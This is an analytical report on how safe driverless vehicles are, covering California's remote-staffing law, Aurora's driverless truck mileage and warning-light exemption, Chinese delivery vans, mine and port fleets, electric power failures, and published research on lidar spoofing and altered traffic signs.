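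An early version of the bill would have required one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised this ratio as arbitrary. Applied to Waymo's whole fleet in February, it would have required 1,000 agents on duty instead of 70. The version the Assembly Transportation Committee analysed in June set the ratio at one to five, and legislators later dropped the ratio. A fixed ratio is a poor safeguard because it would require the same number of staff whether cars need help every 3 miles or every 300.

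The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), instead requires companies to have enough staff to respond immediately whenever a vehicle or an emergency worker needs them, except when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the vehicle's connection. Companies must also secure enough network capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions in their own plans. The capacity requirement would help in a blackout like San Francisco's only if the company had planned for hundreds of cars needing help at once.

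Legislators also narrowed the rules on location and licences, which in June covered remote assistants as well as remote drivers. The final law requires only remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Waymo can therefore keep its assistants in the Philippines, and Tesla's remote staff are already in the United States. The law's preamble still states that anyone "providing remote input" must be in the country, to avoid longer delays, but the narrower rule fits the evidence on delay better.

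From July 2028, companies must also give the state quarterly records of immobilisations, obstructions and how quickly their crews reach a vehicle, and the state will publish a summary for each company. The summaries will show how often help failed or came late, but the law does not require companies to record how often their vehicles sent a request for help.

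## Driverless trucks on public highways

The safety record of robotaxis is a poor guide to how driverless trucks will perform. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways, where driverless trucks do most of their driving. A truck is also much heavier than a taxi, and a crew may need hours to reach one that has broken down.

### What changes when the vehicle is a truck

A fully loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 20 times as much as a car, so at the same speed it carries about 20 times as much energy into a collision. It also needs more road to stop. Suppose a car and a loaded truck are both travelling at 65 mph on a dry road when an obstacle appears, and each human driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, and the truck by 4.5. The truck's air brakes also take half a second to build up pressure. In the last row,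 software drives the truck and reacts in 0.3 seconds.

| | Distance before the brakes take hold | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, human driver | 44 m | 60 m | 104 m |
| Truck, human driver | 58 m | 94 m | 152 m |
| Truck, software | 23 m | 94 m | 117 m |

At the point where the car has stopped, the human-driven truck is still travelling at more than 45 mph. The software's faster reactions shorten the truck's stopping distance by 35 metres, but it still needs more room than a human-driven car. On a wet road where the driverless truck can brake only two-thirds as hard, its stopping distance rises to about 164 metres. The sensors have to recognise a stopped car or a piece of tyre from that far away, including at night. A robotaxi at 25 mph needs only about 12 metres to stop. Swerving is also riskier in a truck because a loaded trailer can tip over.

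Trucks have fewer safe places to stop than cars. A tractor with a standard trailer is about 70 feet long and 8.5 feet wide, which leaves 18 inches to spare on a 10-foot shoulder. Bridges and roadworks may have no shoulder.

Help is also further away. Aurora opened a 600-mile driverless route from Fort Worth to El Paso in October 2025, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). If recovery crews waited only at the two ends, a truck that failed halfway would be more than four and a half hours from help at 65 mph, and thieves could reach the cargo first. Crews stationed along the route would shorten the wait, but they are expensive until they have many trucks to serve.

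The trailer often belongs to a customer and may have few sensors, so the tractor's instruments may not detect an overheating wheel bearing 60 feet behind them. A human driver might see the smoke in the mirror, or find the fault while walking around the truck at a rest stop.

### Miles with an observer and miles without

Aurora began driverless freight runs in May 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). The most likely reason is that the trucks still had some prototype parts, which Aurora mentioned on an earnings call that summer (StatementDog's *Aurora Innovation Inc (AUR) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2025). An observer who is there in case an unproven part fails is doing one of a driver's jobs, even if the software does all the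 steering.

Aurora kept counting these miles as driverless. Its total passed 100,000 in October 2025 and 250,000 in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Nearly all of those miles must have had an observer aboard. Aurora had only five trucks operating in autumn 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Even if all five had started on the first day and each had driven 500 miles a day, they would have covered only 35,000 miles in the two weeks before the observers returned, and the real figure was probably much lower.

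The other miles were strictly driverless only if the observer could not take the controls. Otherwise, they need the same correction as any other supervised driving.

Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that the company still planned to keep drivers in its autonomous trucks for now. Aurora avoided this restriction by buying tractors from another maker, International, and paying the engineering firm Roush to convert them. In May, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) said the new fleet would allow driverless running without a "partner-requested observer". Aurora had launched these trucks by the end of July, for a network of 10 routes across the southern United States (Aurora, 2026). Most of its trucks' miles with an empty cab therefore probably date from the second half of 2026.

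Its competitors are further behind on public motorways. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas in the autumn, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), but Volvo had said in July that it would not start driverless runs until early 2027. Kodiak was still preparing to launch unsupervised motorway runs in December, according to Guthrie's *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks* (2026).

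Aurora's early miles were also mostly in good weather. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the company had not finished validating driverless operation in rain and heavy wind, and expected to do so with its January 2026 software release. Human truck drivers work in the rain, so comparing their crash rate with Aurora's over its first 100,000 miles would favour Aurora.

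Aurora reported in October 2025 that all its driverless loads had arrived on time and that its system had caused no collisions. The first claim does not show how often bad weather kept a truck at the terminal. The second excludes any collisions that Aurora blamed on somebody else.

### How little the mileage can prove

Truck crashes kill more than 5,000 people a year in the United States (Fong 2026, *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*). Large trucks drive roughly 330 billion miles a year there, so about 1.5 people die per 100 million truck miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 200 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

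Aurora's 250,000 miles are about one 800th of that. Human-driven trucks would be involved in an average of about 0.004 deaths over the same distance. Even if Aurora's trucks were 100 times as deadly, they would have had about a two-in-three chance of covering 250,000 miles without a death. The lack of a fatal crash provides almost no evidence about their death rate, with or without observers.

The right benchmark is probably stricter still, because the national figure covers trucks on every kind of road, and interstates have fewer deaths per mile than most other roads. If human truck drivers on Aurora's routes have half the national death rate, the fleet would need to drive 400 million miles.

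Injury crashes could be used to compare driverless trucks with the national rate sooner than fatal crashes could, because large trucks are in roughly 20 times as many of them. About 10 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show a rate below the national one, compared with about 200 million miles without a fatal crash. If Aurora reaches its target of 200 driverless trucks and each drives 500 miles a day, the fleet will cover 10 million miles in 100 days and 200 million in five and a half years. For the comparison to work, the company would have to publish its miles with an empty cab separately and count every injury crash regardless of blame.

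### Lights instead of warning triangles

When a truck stops on a US highway for anything other than traffic, its driver must switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out reflective triangles or flares. On a motorway the furthest triangle goes 200 feet behind the truck. A driverless truck has nobody on board to set these out, so in 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead.

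The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American trucking, refused the companies an exemption in December 2024. By law it may grant one only if the result is likely to be at least as safe as following the rule. The companies relied on two studies from 2022, and FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) explains why the agency found neither convincing.

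In the first study, which Waymo paid for, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track, half by day and half at night. At a curve in daylight, all 12 drivers tested with triangles noticed and recognised the truck, compared with 9 of the 12 tested with lights. The agency called the lights' result significantly worse. But if the two devices were equally good, chance alone would put all three misses in the lights group about one time in nine. The result is therefore weak evidence that the lights are worse, and it falls far short of showing that they are as good, which the companies had to prove.

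Aurora ran the second study beside Interstate 45 in Texas, using sensors on a parked truck to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. Overall, slightly more vehicles responded to the lights than to the triangles, but the triangles did better in five of the eight combinations of road shape and daylight or darkness. Aurora tested each device for only eight minutes in each combination. The sensors may also have missed some of the early reactions that warnings are meant to produce, because those drivers were still out of range.

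Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. Drivers may have been reacting to the truck itself, in which case both devices would have scored well even if neither helped.

The lights are mounted on the cab, about 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear, while the furthest triangle stands 200 feet behind the trailer. A driver approaching at 65 mph reaches that triangle about 2.7 seconds before reaching the cab, so the lights have to be visible from further away to give the same warning. That is easy on a straight road at night. On a bend or just over a hill, the driver of an ordinary truck can move the triangles back to where approaching traffic will see them, but lights mounted on the cab can't be repositioned this way.

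Triangles have their own weaknesses. If 1,500 vehicles an hour use the nearest lane and the driver takes the full ten minutes, 250 vehicles pass before the last triangle is in place, whereas lights can come on at once. Wind can knock triangles over, and the person placing them has to walk along a motorway beside moving traffic. But triangles work without electricity, as the owner of three dump trucks pointed out in a public comment reproduced by CDLLife.

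#### What changed by 2026

FMCSA let Aurora use the lights under a temporary waiver from 10 October 2025 (*Waiver of Warning Device Requirements Terms and Conditions*, 2025), and later waivers extended this until 9 October 2026 (*Waiver of Warning Device Requirements*, 2026). Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption, supporting its application with the same two studies and its experience under the first waiver (*Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2026). Over three months, 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles, with the lights on for nearly 10 hours in total. Aurora reported no faults in the lights and no collisions while its trucks were stopped and using them.

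The lights protect a truck only while it is stopped, so the 10 hours matter more than the 500,000 miles. At 95% confidence, ten hours without a collision rules out only rates higher than about one collision every three hours. A truck on the shoulder with no warning device would very probably also have gone ten hours without a collision. The 500,000 miles are also a poor measure of driverless operation. Aurora's driverless count grew by about 150,000 miles between October and January, so most of the 500,000 miles were not driverless even by its definition.

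The agency granted the exemption, effective 7 October 2026. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the agency concluded from the studies and test data that, under new conditions, the lights would be at least as safe as triangles. The lights must meet a brightness standard, have a back-up power source and come on within five minutes. Companies must file annual reports and tell the agency within five days about certain crashes in which the lights were on or should have been. The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Other companies can use the exemption if they notify the agency and show that they meet its terms.

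These conditions answer some of the objections from 2024, when the companies asked to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness", but the evidence that drivers notice the lights in time had improved much less since then. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, opposed the exemption, arguing that the tests covered too narrow a range of weather, light and traffic. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that autonomous trucking companies welcomed the decision.

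The agency also pointed out that the lights spare drivers from walking into traffic. In 2024 it had given this benefit little weight because a driverless truck has no driver to protect.

Crash reports will show little for years, because collisions with stopped trucks are rare and few driverless trucks are in use. A better test would be to park a truck beside a sharp bend, equip it with warning lights, triangles or neither, and measure how far away approaching drivers begin to slow down or move over. Aurora's 2022 study was similar, but it did not test a truck without either warning and could not observe traffic further back.

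### Inspection without a driver

Police and state officers inspect American trucks at weigh stations and by the roadside. They need the driver's help, for example to press the brake pedal while an officer underneath measures how far the brake rods move. A driverless truck can pull into a weigh station, but it has nobody aboard to press the pedal or answer questions about the load.

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, the body of enforcement officials that sets inspection procedures in North America, approved a different inspection system for driverless trucks in 2022. Company staff who have passed the Alliance's training course inspect the truck before it leaves, and again at set intervals on a long trip. The truck then transmits its inspection status to officers as it passes. Officers can still stop the truck if they see an immediate danger, and can inspect it after a crash.

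This system probably catches more defects before departure than the usual one. Officers inspect only a small share of trucks on any given day and take about one in five of those off the road for faults, though they tend to pick trucks that look neglected. Under the new system, somebody trained to the officers' standard checks every truck, but that inspector works for the company that wants the load to leave. States could test whether this matters by having their own officers re-inspect a random sample of trucks that company staff have just passed and publishing how many had defects.

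Neither kind of inspection can find a fault that develops 200 miles into the trip. Human drivers also have to recheck their cargo along the way, unless the trailer is sealed and they have orders not to open it. Boxed goods in a sealed trailer are therefore easier to carry without a driver than steel pipes strapped to a flatbed, which can fall onto the road if a strap loosens.

### The dispute in California

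Until 2026, California banned tests of autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the ban on 28 April and gave Aurora and Kodiak the first permits in August. Access to California matters commercially because, as Fong notes, it would let driverless trucks run between the warehouses inland of Los Angeles and Fort Worth. One human driver cannot complete that trip in a shift, since federal rules allow only 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break.

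Popa reports that the permits require a safety driver behind the wheel and allow trucks on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between destinations. By mid-August Kodiak had a handful of trucks running, mostly around its office in Mountain View.

Teamsters California, a union that represents truck drivers, had already gone to court on 5 August. It asked a judge in Alameda County to repeal the new rules, arguing that the department had avoided its duty to study and publish their economic effects and had not properly weighed the danger to other road users. The union has an interest in keeping drivers employed, but that doesn't make its complaint about safety wrong. Trucks had driven so few miles without anyone in the cab that the department could not have estimated the risk from crash records.

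The companies' main safety argument is that crashes involving human-driven trucks kill 5,000 people a year. Software does not get tired, drink or look at a phone, but the death toll is only an upper limit on the lives a particular system could save. If tiredness caused one truck crash in eight, software that drove exactly like a rested human would prevent those crashes, but a new kind of mistake that caused as many would cancel the benefit. Roughly one in six people killed in truck crashes is in the truck, so removing the driver saves some lives regardless of how well the software drives.

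Fong argues that safety depends more on regulation and social investment than on technology, and he notes that many small trucking companies regularly break basic rules. He also sees the driver shortage as an opportunity for unions to organise, so he is no more neutral than the companies. Even so, if stricter enforcement of working hours would prevent many of the crashes that tired drivers cause, regulators should compare driverless trucks with a well-run human fleet as well as with the current average.

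Fatigue is also a problem in the tests, because supervising a truck on a long motorway run is the kind of monotonous work that made simulator volunteers drowsy. California's requirement for a person at the wheel therefore protects other road users less as a run gets longer.

A win for the Teamsters would not settle whether the trucks are safe. The department could carry out the missing studies and adopt much the same rules again. A bill in Congress would override state laws on autonomous trucks, which could make the case irrelevant before a California court decides it.

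## Electric delivery vans, mine trucks and port vehicles

Chinese makers have put tens of thousands of small driverless electric delivery vans on the streets, while Aurora has fewer than 200 driverless trucks. Mining companies have run haul trucks without drivers since 2008. The van and mining fleets provide less evidence about operating without a driver than their size or years of use would suggest, because the van makers announce distances without injury counts and the mine trucks work where few people are nearby.

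### How many vans, and how far they drive

A typical driverless delivery van is a cargo box with no cab that carries parcels between a courier's depot and smaller pick-up points, where people load and unload it. *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026) reports that Neolix has more than 30,000 vans in over 320 cities, and that they have driven more than 260 million km. Its rival Zelos had a fleet of similar size that had driven 250 million km by September, according to 雷锋网's *从一台车出发到三百城* (2026). The two companies' vans have driven about 317 million miles in total, more than Waymo's 271.3 million up to June.

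The vans reached these totals because there are many of them. Neolix's vans have averaged about 8,700 km each since the company began, a distance a Waymo car covers in four weeks. Neither total separates driving on public streets from driving on private sites, or shows how often an employee was following the van.

The number of driverless vans in use in China is uncertain. An industry association counted 47,000 by the end of March, 53.2% of them from Zelos, according to 紫牛新闻's *无人配送“即买即用”成真 九识智能率先实现L4无图规模化量产* (2026). In August the State Post Bureau put the number of driverless courier vans in use at just over 16,000, according to 中新网's *中国国家邮政局：全国多地投用超1.6万台无人快递车* (2026). The bureau's figure leaves out vans that carry groceries or factory parts, and the association's may include idle vans. An incident rate based on the smaller number would be nearly three times as high as one based on the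 larger.

By December, Zelos had its driving system in more than 40,000 vehicles, but only about 5,000 of them were in its own city fleet, according to *九识AI运力服务规模持续扩大，预计2027年初ARR有望突破1亿美元* (刘, 2026). Customers presumably run most of the rest, so staff at thousands of depots clean the sensors, set routes and fetch stuck vans.

### Slow vehicles under local rules

China has no national speed limit for the vans. Local limits range from 15 to 45 km/h, and some cities put the vans in cycle lanes while others allow them on the right-hand edge of the road, according to 大河报's *交警吐槽“它听不懂人话，根本不听指挥”* (2026). Beijing's trial rules, *北京市无人配送车道路测试与商业示范管理办法（试行）*, treat a van much like a bicycle. It must stay in the cycle lane, travel at no more than 15 km/h, and measure no more than 3 metres long and 1.1 metres wide.

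A van at 45 km/h carries nine times as much energy into a collision as the same van at 15 km/h, and it must recognise obstacles much earlier to avoid one. A depot manager in the city of Luoyang told 大河报 that his van gives a spoken warning about 2 metres from an obstacle and stops at about 1.5 metres. Even with hard braking and no delay, a vehicle can stop within 1.5 metres only from about 16 km/h or less. From 45 km/h the braking alone takes 11 metres, so a last-moment stop gives little protection. The vehicles are also getting heavier. *九识CEO孔旗：物理AI正成为资本配置新重心，无人驾驶货运出海已不再是单一产品输出* (2026), in 每日经济新闻, reported that Zelos launched a van in the 2.5-tonne class in September.

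Cycle lanes keep the vans away from fast cars but put them among riders, who have no bodywork to protect them. Many riders also travel faster than 15 km/h and may swing out into traffic to pass the vans.

Chinese law has not settled whether a driverless delivery van is a motor vehicle. 新法治报's *无人配送车如何罚谁担责？* (2026) explains that the vans fit the legal definition, but a motor vehicle needs registration, compulsory insurance and a licensed driver. In May 2026, police in Jiangxi province stopped a van with a home-made number plate on a national highway. They could impound it and summon the company, but the province had no penalty for running an unregistered van.

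A standard from China's police ministry, in force since 1 July, covers all types of delivery van. It requires a van to save at least the last 90 seconds of data before a crash or failure, including its speed, what it sensed and any remote commands. The operator must keep the record for a year. Existing vans have until August 2027 to comply. The standard is only a recommendation, so police can use it to judge whether a van is acceptable but not to fine anyone. If the police collected those records centrally, along with distances driven, China could work out a crash rate for the vans sooner than almost any other country.

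### Crashes and blocked roads

The evidence so far consists of individual incidents, many known only because a bystander filmed them. These incidents show what goes wrong, but nobody can calculate an incident rate from them.

In Qingdao, a van rear-ended a Tesla and set off a chain collision with a truck ahead. Police held the operator fully responsible. The operator had bought 3 million yuan of general liability cover, but the city required 5 million yuan of insurance specific to driverless vans, according to 北京青年报's *无人车追尾事故敲响新业态治理警钟* (2026). In Xianyang, a Zelos van dragged an electric scooter that was lying in the road, apparently after an earlier accident. A driver would probably have heard the scraping. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1438* lists the case, with no reported injuries.

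Several vans have handled roadworks badly. One in Guangdong province drove into a trench and tipped over, according to 快科技's *人工智能“踩大坑”！* (2026). In Hohhot, a van kept heading for a closed section of road while the crew waved at it, until one of them threw a traffic cone. Staff responsible for the van told 快科技, in *无人快递车硬闯路政围挡* (2026), that rain or dirt on the lidar and cameras can stop a van from recognising cones. A single splash of mud can therefore disable both kinds of sensor, and there is no driver on board to clean them.

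Blocked roads are the more common complaint. On 24 November 2026, a vegetable-delivery van in Xi'an sat through a green light for several minutes with buses queuing behind it. The operator suspected that the camera had falsely detected an obstacle, according to 凤凰网's *无人配送车停路口不走，多辆公交车被堵* (2026), and remote staff had to restart the van. In August, a Zelos van in the same city had pulled out of a queue during the school run and driven the wrong way into the path of a bus. 新京报's *西安一无人配送车高峰期逆行挡停公交车* (2026) reports that Zelos first attributed this to a mistake in the route setting.

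Several driverless vans stopped one behind another in a one-way street in Shenzhen on 6 August. The operator blamed a broken-down bus, according to 深圳新闻网's *多辆自动物流车“趴窝”堵路？* (2026). That is a reasonable explanation for the first van, but human drivers reversed or went round the bus, while the vans waited until staff steered them out.

A van with no cab is also harder to move than a Waymo, which San Francisco's firefighters can climb into and drive away. 中华网's *无人快递车堵住马路被叉车叉走* (2026) reports that police in Xingtai spent more than three hours with a van that had broken down in the middle of the road. Its wheels had locked, so they could not push it, and a forklift eventually carried it away.

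The most worrying account comes from a traffic police commander in Henan, who spoke to 大河报 under a false name. He said that officers were holding back traffic so that schoolchildren could cross, but vans kept edging forward because the light was green. The officers eventually moved the people aside and let the van go first. This is one man's recollection, but the same problem, software that cannot read gestures, also occurred in Hohhot and Xingtai.

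The closest figure to a failure rate comes from the Luoyang depot, which has run one van for a year, on trips of about half an hour, with essentially no crashes. The van froze twice after emergency braking, and somebody had to go out to it each time. If all 16,000 courier vans froze at the same rate, there would be almost 90 call-outs a day across China. But one van is a tiny sample, and two failures are consistent with anything from about 10 to 320 call-outs a day. Even 10 a day would be enough for regular reports in local newspapers.

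Slow and light vehicles can also hurt people without hitting them. In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a small delivery robot made by Starship, a type that mostly travels on pavements, ran a red light. A bus braked sharply, injuring nine passengers. Starship blamed an illuminated billboard behind the signal and a faulty light sensor, according to IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026).

Einride, a Swedish company, applies the cabless design to full-sized electric trucks. In 2019 one of its trucks began carrying goods on a short stretch of public road in Sweden, at 5 km/h. At that speed even a loaded truck can stop within a metre, so the operation was very safe but provided little evidence about faster driving. Most of the electric trucks in Einride's fleet have human drivers, so its fleet totals cannot be compared with those of Neolix or Zelos.

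### How mines keep people away from trucks

A large haul truck weighs several hundred tonnes when loaded, and its driver cannot see a person standing close to the front wheels. Mines in Western Australia's iron-ore region now run hundreds of these trucks with nobody aboard. This depends more on controlling who is in the area than on how well the trucks detect what is around them.

The mine draws a boundary around the driverless zone and controls the entrances. Every vehicle that a person drives inside must carry a satellite positioning unit and a radio so the central system can track it. That system assigns each truck a stretch of road and will not assign the same stretch to two vehicles. People on foot may enter only after staff have stopped the trucks in that area. Workers also carry a device that halts every truck within range. A truck that loses its radio link for more than a moment stops,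 which is nearly always the right response because no vehicle is following it at 65 mph.

Caterpillar and Rio Tinto report excellent results from driverless mine trucks, though both have a commercial interest in the figures. Caterpillar, one of the two main suppliers, reports more than 300 million km with no lost-time injury attributed to its driverless trucks. By the rule of three, the true rate is then probably below one per 100 million km. Part of the safety gain comes from removing the driver, who was the person most exposed to a rollover or collision. Rio Tinto reported that each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, or nearly two hours more a day, largely because driverless trucks need no breaks or shift changes.

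Accidents in Western Australia show how the method can fail. In 2014 a water truck with a human driver collided with a driverless haul truck at a junction, and the state's mining regulator published the case as a warning to other mines. The water truck was allowed in the zone, but its driver and the haul truck's control system had different information about where each vehicle would go. In February 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine backed into a parked one after trouble with the wireless network. A month later, two driverless trucks collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine after heavy rain.

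The two 2019 collisions damaged only machinery because nobody was aboard the trucks. The wet road is the most instructive case because a central system can track every truck's position to within centimetres and still mispredict how far one will slide. A mine that accepts producing less ore can lower the speed limit or halt the fleet until the road dries, but a city cannot clear its streets whenever it rains.

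### Ports and yards

Driverless vehicles also work on the flat ground of container ports. At the Altenwerder terminal in Hamburg, driverless carriers have moved containers between the quay cranes and the storage blocks since 2002. They follow markers buried in the ground, in an area that people do not enter while the carriers are running.

Injury and downtime figures for individual automated ports are hard to find. Reliability has probably suffered at many of these ports. In a 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, operators reported that automation had cut running costs by 15% to 35% but lowered productivity by 7% to 15%. The survey did not separate the effects of the vehicles from those of the cranes and software.

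More recently, vehicles built for streets have begun to operate in ports. *Zelos opens RoboVan experience center at Port of Antwerp-Bruges* (Monika, 2026) reports that Zelos now runs vans regularly on a route in the port so that freight companies can assess them. The route would be a good place to record injuries, near misses and hours out of service, because the port's operators know what else is moving there.

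A death at a Shenzhen parcel depot shows how much a closed site's safety depends on its layout. On 10 May 2026 a truck driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake and killed a person. The district government's investigation, 龙华区人民政府's *龙华观湖环观南路70号“5·10”一般车辆伤害事故调查报告*, blamed the driver's mistake, his employer's lack of training, and the warehouse operator's failure to put up fences or bollards where people and vehicles mixed. Driving software would have prevented the pedal error, but bollards might have saved the victim even with the same driver at the wheel. A company that installs both fences and driverless trucks therefore cannot credit the whole improvement to the trucks.

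### What electric drive changes

Electric motors make a vehicle easier to automate because they have few moving parts and software can control them directly. They also change what happens when the power fails.

An electric car has a large high-voltage battery for the motor. A converter feeds power from this battery to a low-voltage circuit, usually 12 volts, which runs the steering assistance, brake controls, computers, lights and locks. If the converter fails, a small second battery powers that circuit for a while. In late 2024 Hyundai recalled about 145,000 electric cars in the United States because a charging unit could stop supplying the low-voltage circuit. The small battery would then run down, and the car could lose drive power. The driver got a warning and usually had time to pull over, and the brake pedal still worked hydraulically.

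In a driverless vehicle, the low-voltage circuit also powers the sensors and computers that do the driving. If these draw 1 kilowatt and the small battery holds half a kilowatt-hour, the battery alone can run them for at most half an hour, and less once the steering motor starts working. Two steering motors and two computers give little protection if they all depend on the same converter. Each set needs its own power supply, with a switch that isolates a short circuit before it lowers the voltage in both. Hyundai's recall is evidence that the fault occurs, but it involved cars with drivers. No published account traces a van stoppage to this fault, though the locked wheels in Xingtai are consistent with a loss of power in a van whose parking brake needs power to release.

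Battery fires in electric cars seem to be rarer than fuel fires in petrol cars. But a failing battery often smokes, hisses or smells before it burns, and nobody is in an empty van to notice. In 2024 Jaguar recalled some 2019 I-PACEs, the model that Waymo converted for its fleet, because their batteries could overheat and catch fire. It advised owners to park outdoors and away from buildings. A driverless car under the same warning would need an equivalent instruction in its software, because the nearest kerb may be beside a building. There is no public record of how often driverless vehicles catch fire, or of whether they stop in a safe place when they do.

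Doors are a better documented problem. In September 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla Model Ys whose electric outside door handles could stop working when the low-voltage supply was weak. In some cases a child was inside. From January 2027 China will require new car models to have mechanical door releases inside and outside. A mechanical release matters more in a robotaxi, where the passenger may never have sat in that model and has no driver to ask, although the doors did open in the Wuhan stoppage.

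Charging without people already works on closed sites. Altenwerder's battery-powered carriers drive themselves to charging stations. At the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, where the operator Huaneng introduced 100 cabless electric trucks in 2025, machines swap the batteries. Street fleets still mostly depend on someone to plug the vehicles in. Vehicles that charge at one depot share its electricity supply, so a power cut can keep the whole fleet from going out the next morning. A stuck vehicle also keeps using power. Drawing 1 kilowatt for three hours uses about as much energy as driving a small van 20 km, so the van may not have enough charge left to return to its depot.

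### Why the fence does not travel

The mines' record is strong evidence that keeping people and vehicles apart prevents injuries, but much weaker evidence about how a driverless vehicle behaves around people, because it includes so few encounters with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mine truck comes near an unprotected person once every 100,000 km, while a delivery van passes ten every kilometre. The trucks would have 3,000 encounters in their 300 million km, and the van would have as many in 300 km.

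A mine can also require everyone who enters to carry a radio and take a training course. A van operator can't set such conditions on a public street, where the van may meet children, dogs or the driver of a broken-down bus. Stopping a mine's trucks only loses production, but a van that stops in the street may delay an ambulance.

Cities can also keep delivery vans somewhat separate from people and other traffic. The Luoyang depot sends its van out only after 8:30 in the morning, once the rush has eased. A city could go further and restrict heavier vans to night hours or to lanes with a kerb on both sides. These measures help less at the end of the route, where the van has to go near people to make deliveries.

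## Security when nobody is in the vehicle

A human driver is an independent check on a vehicle's software, because a hacker can't control the driver's eyes or hands through the vehicle's network. A driver who feels the car turn towards a wall can brake, whether a worn part or a hacker caused the turn. A mine's fence keeps out people who want to tamper with its driverless trucks, but on a public street a stranger can aim a laser at a driverless vehicle or hold a sign in front of it, and nobody at the wheel will notice.

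Driverless vehicles also depend more on data links and central servers, which supply them with trips, maps, software and remote advice. But removing the driver prevents a few kinds of crime, because thieves can't force a driver out at gunpoint or bribe one to leave a trailer unlocked.

The main routes of attack differ in how many vehicles each could affect.

| Route | Example | Vehicles within reach |
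|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A laser hides an obstacle | Those passing one spot |
| Signs and markings | A false sign changes the software's decision | Those passing one spot |
| Vehicle's network | A false command reaches the brakes | One, or every vehicle with the same flaw |
| Remote-assistance links | Somebody blocks the link or sends false advice | One area, or the whole fleet |
| Software updates | A harmful update looks genuine | The whole fleet |
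| Physical interference | Somebody blocks, burns or robs a vehicle | One or a few |

An attack through a server or a software update could disable an entire fleet at once. Faults shared across vehicles can have the same effect, which an average failure rate does not show.

### Lasers and mirrors

A strong laser aimed at a lidar can overwrite the readings from the sensor's own pulses, adding a false object or hiding a real one. Earlier tests had worked only on sensors that were stationary or moving at 5 km/h or less. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tried the attack on a private road against a car travelling at up to 60 km/h (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*). A person drove the car, which had a lidar on its roof, towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

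A laser attack on one recent lidar sensor hid a pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car needs about that distance to brake from 60 km/h, so one that relied on this lidar alone would probably have hit a person in its lane.

Another recent sensor marks its pulses so that it can recognise them when they return. At 60 km/h, the attack still worked every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres. The software also missed the pedestrian about half the time at that closer range without any attack, so the test shows little about how well the marking protects a car where it matters most.

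The researchers also attacked a small research vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit it at about 5 km/h. In another run, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The vehicle detected objects with only an older lidar, whereas a Waymo also has cameras and radar. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to attacking real robotaxis, but they did not test one. They warned companies before publishing.

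Many newer lidars already vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the method used to create the false wall. The hiding attack is harder to prevent, but it leaves an unusual pattern of noise that software could detect. The car could then slow down, making a collision less likely, though an attacker who only wanted to block the street would still succeed.

Lasers can also mislead a vehicle about its position. In road tests with ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three popular lidar-based positioning methods tested. A vehicle that checked its lidar-based position against satellite signals and lane markings might detect such an error.

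In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirror-like surfaces to add false objects to a lidar's view and hide real ones. They measured the effect in controlled experiments with real sensors, then used simulation to show that it could make the Autoware driving software drive dangerously. Varying or marking the lidar's pulses would not prevent this, because the mirror reflects the lidar's own light. Comparing lidar data with camera or radar data might help, since radar waves reflect differently.

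Fooling a sensor does not necessarily cause a crash. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, drones and robots and traced how each error would spread through the rest of the system. A false car ahead has to persist from one reading to the next and outweigh what the cameras show. To trigger hard braking directly, it also has to appear very close, and creating a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar is difficult. But software later in the system can also make an error worse. If it predicts that a more distant false car is about to cut in, the vehicle may brake anyway.

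### Misleading signs

Attackers can also use altered traffic signs, which are cheaper than lasers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using signs with changes designed to be hard for people to notice. This showed that the attack was possible on one system, but not that it would work on others.

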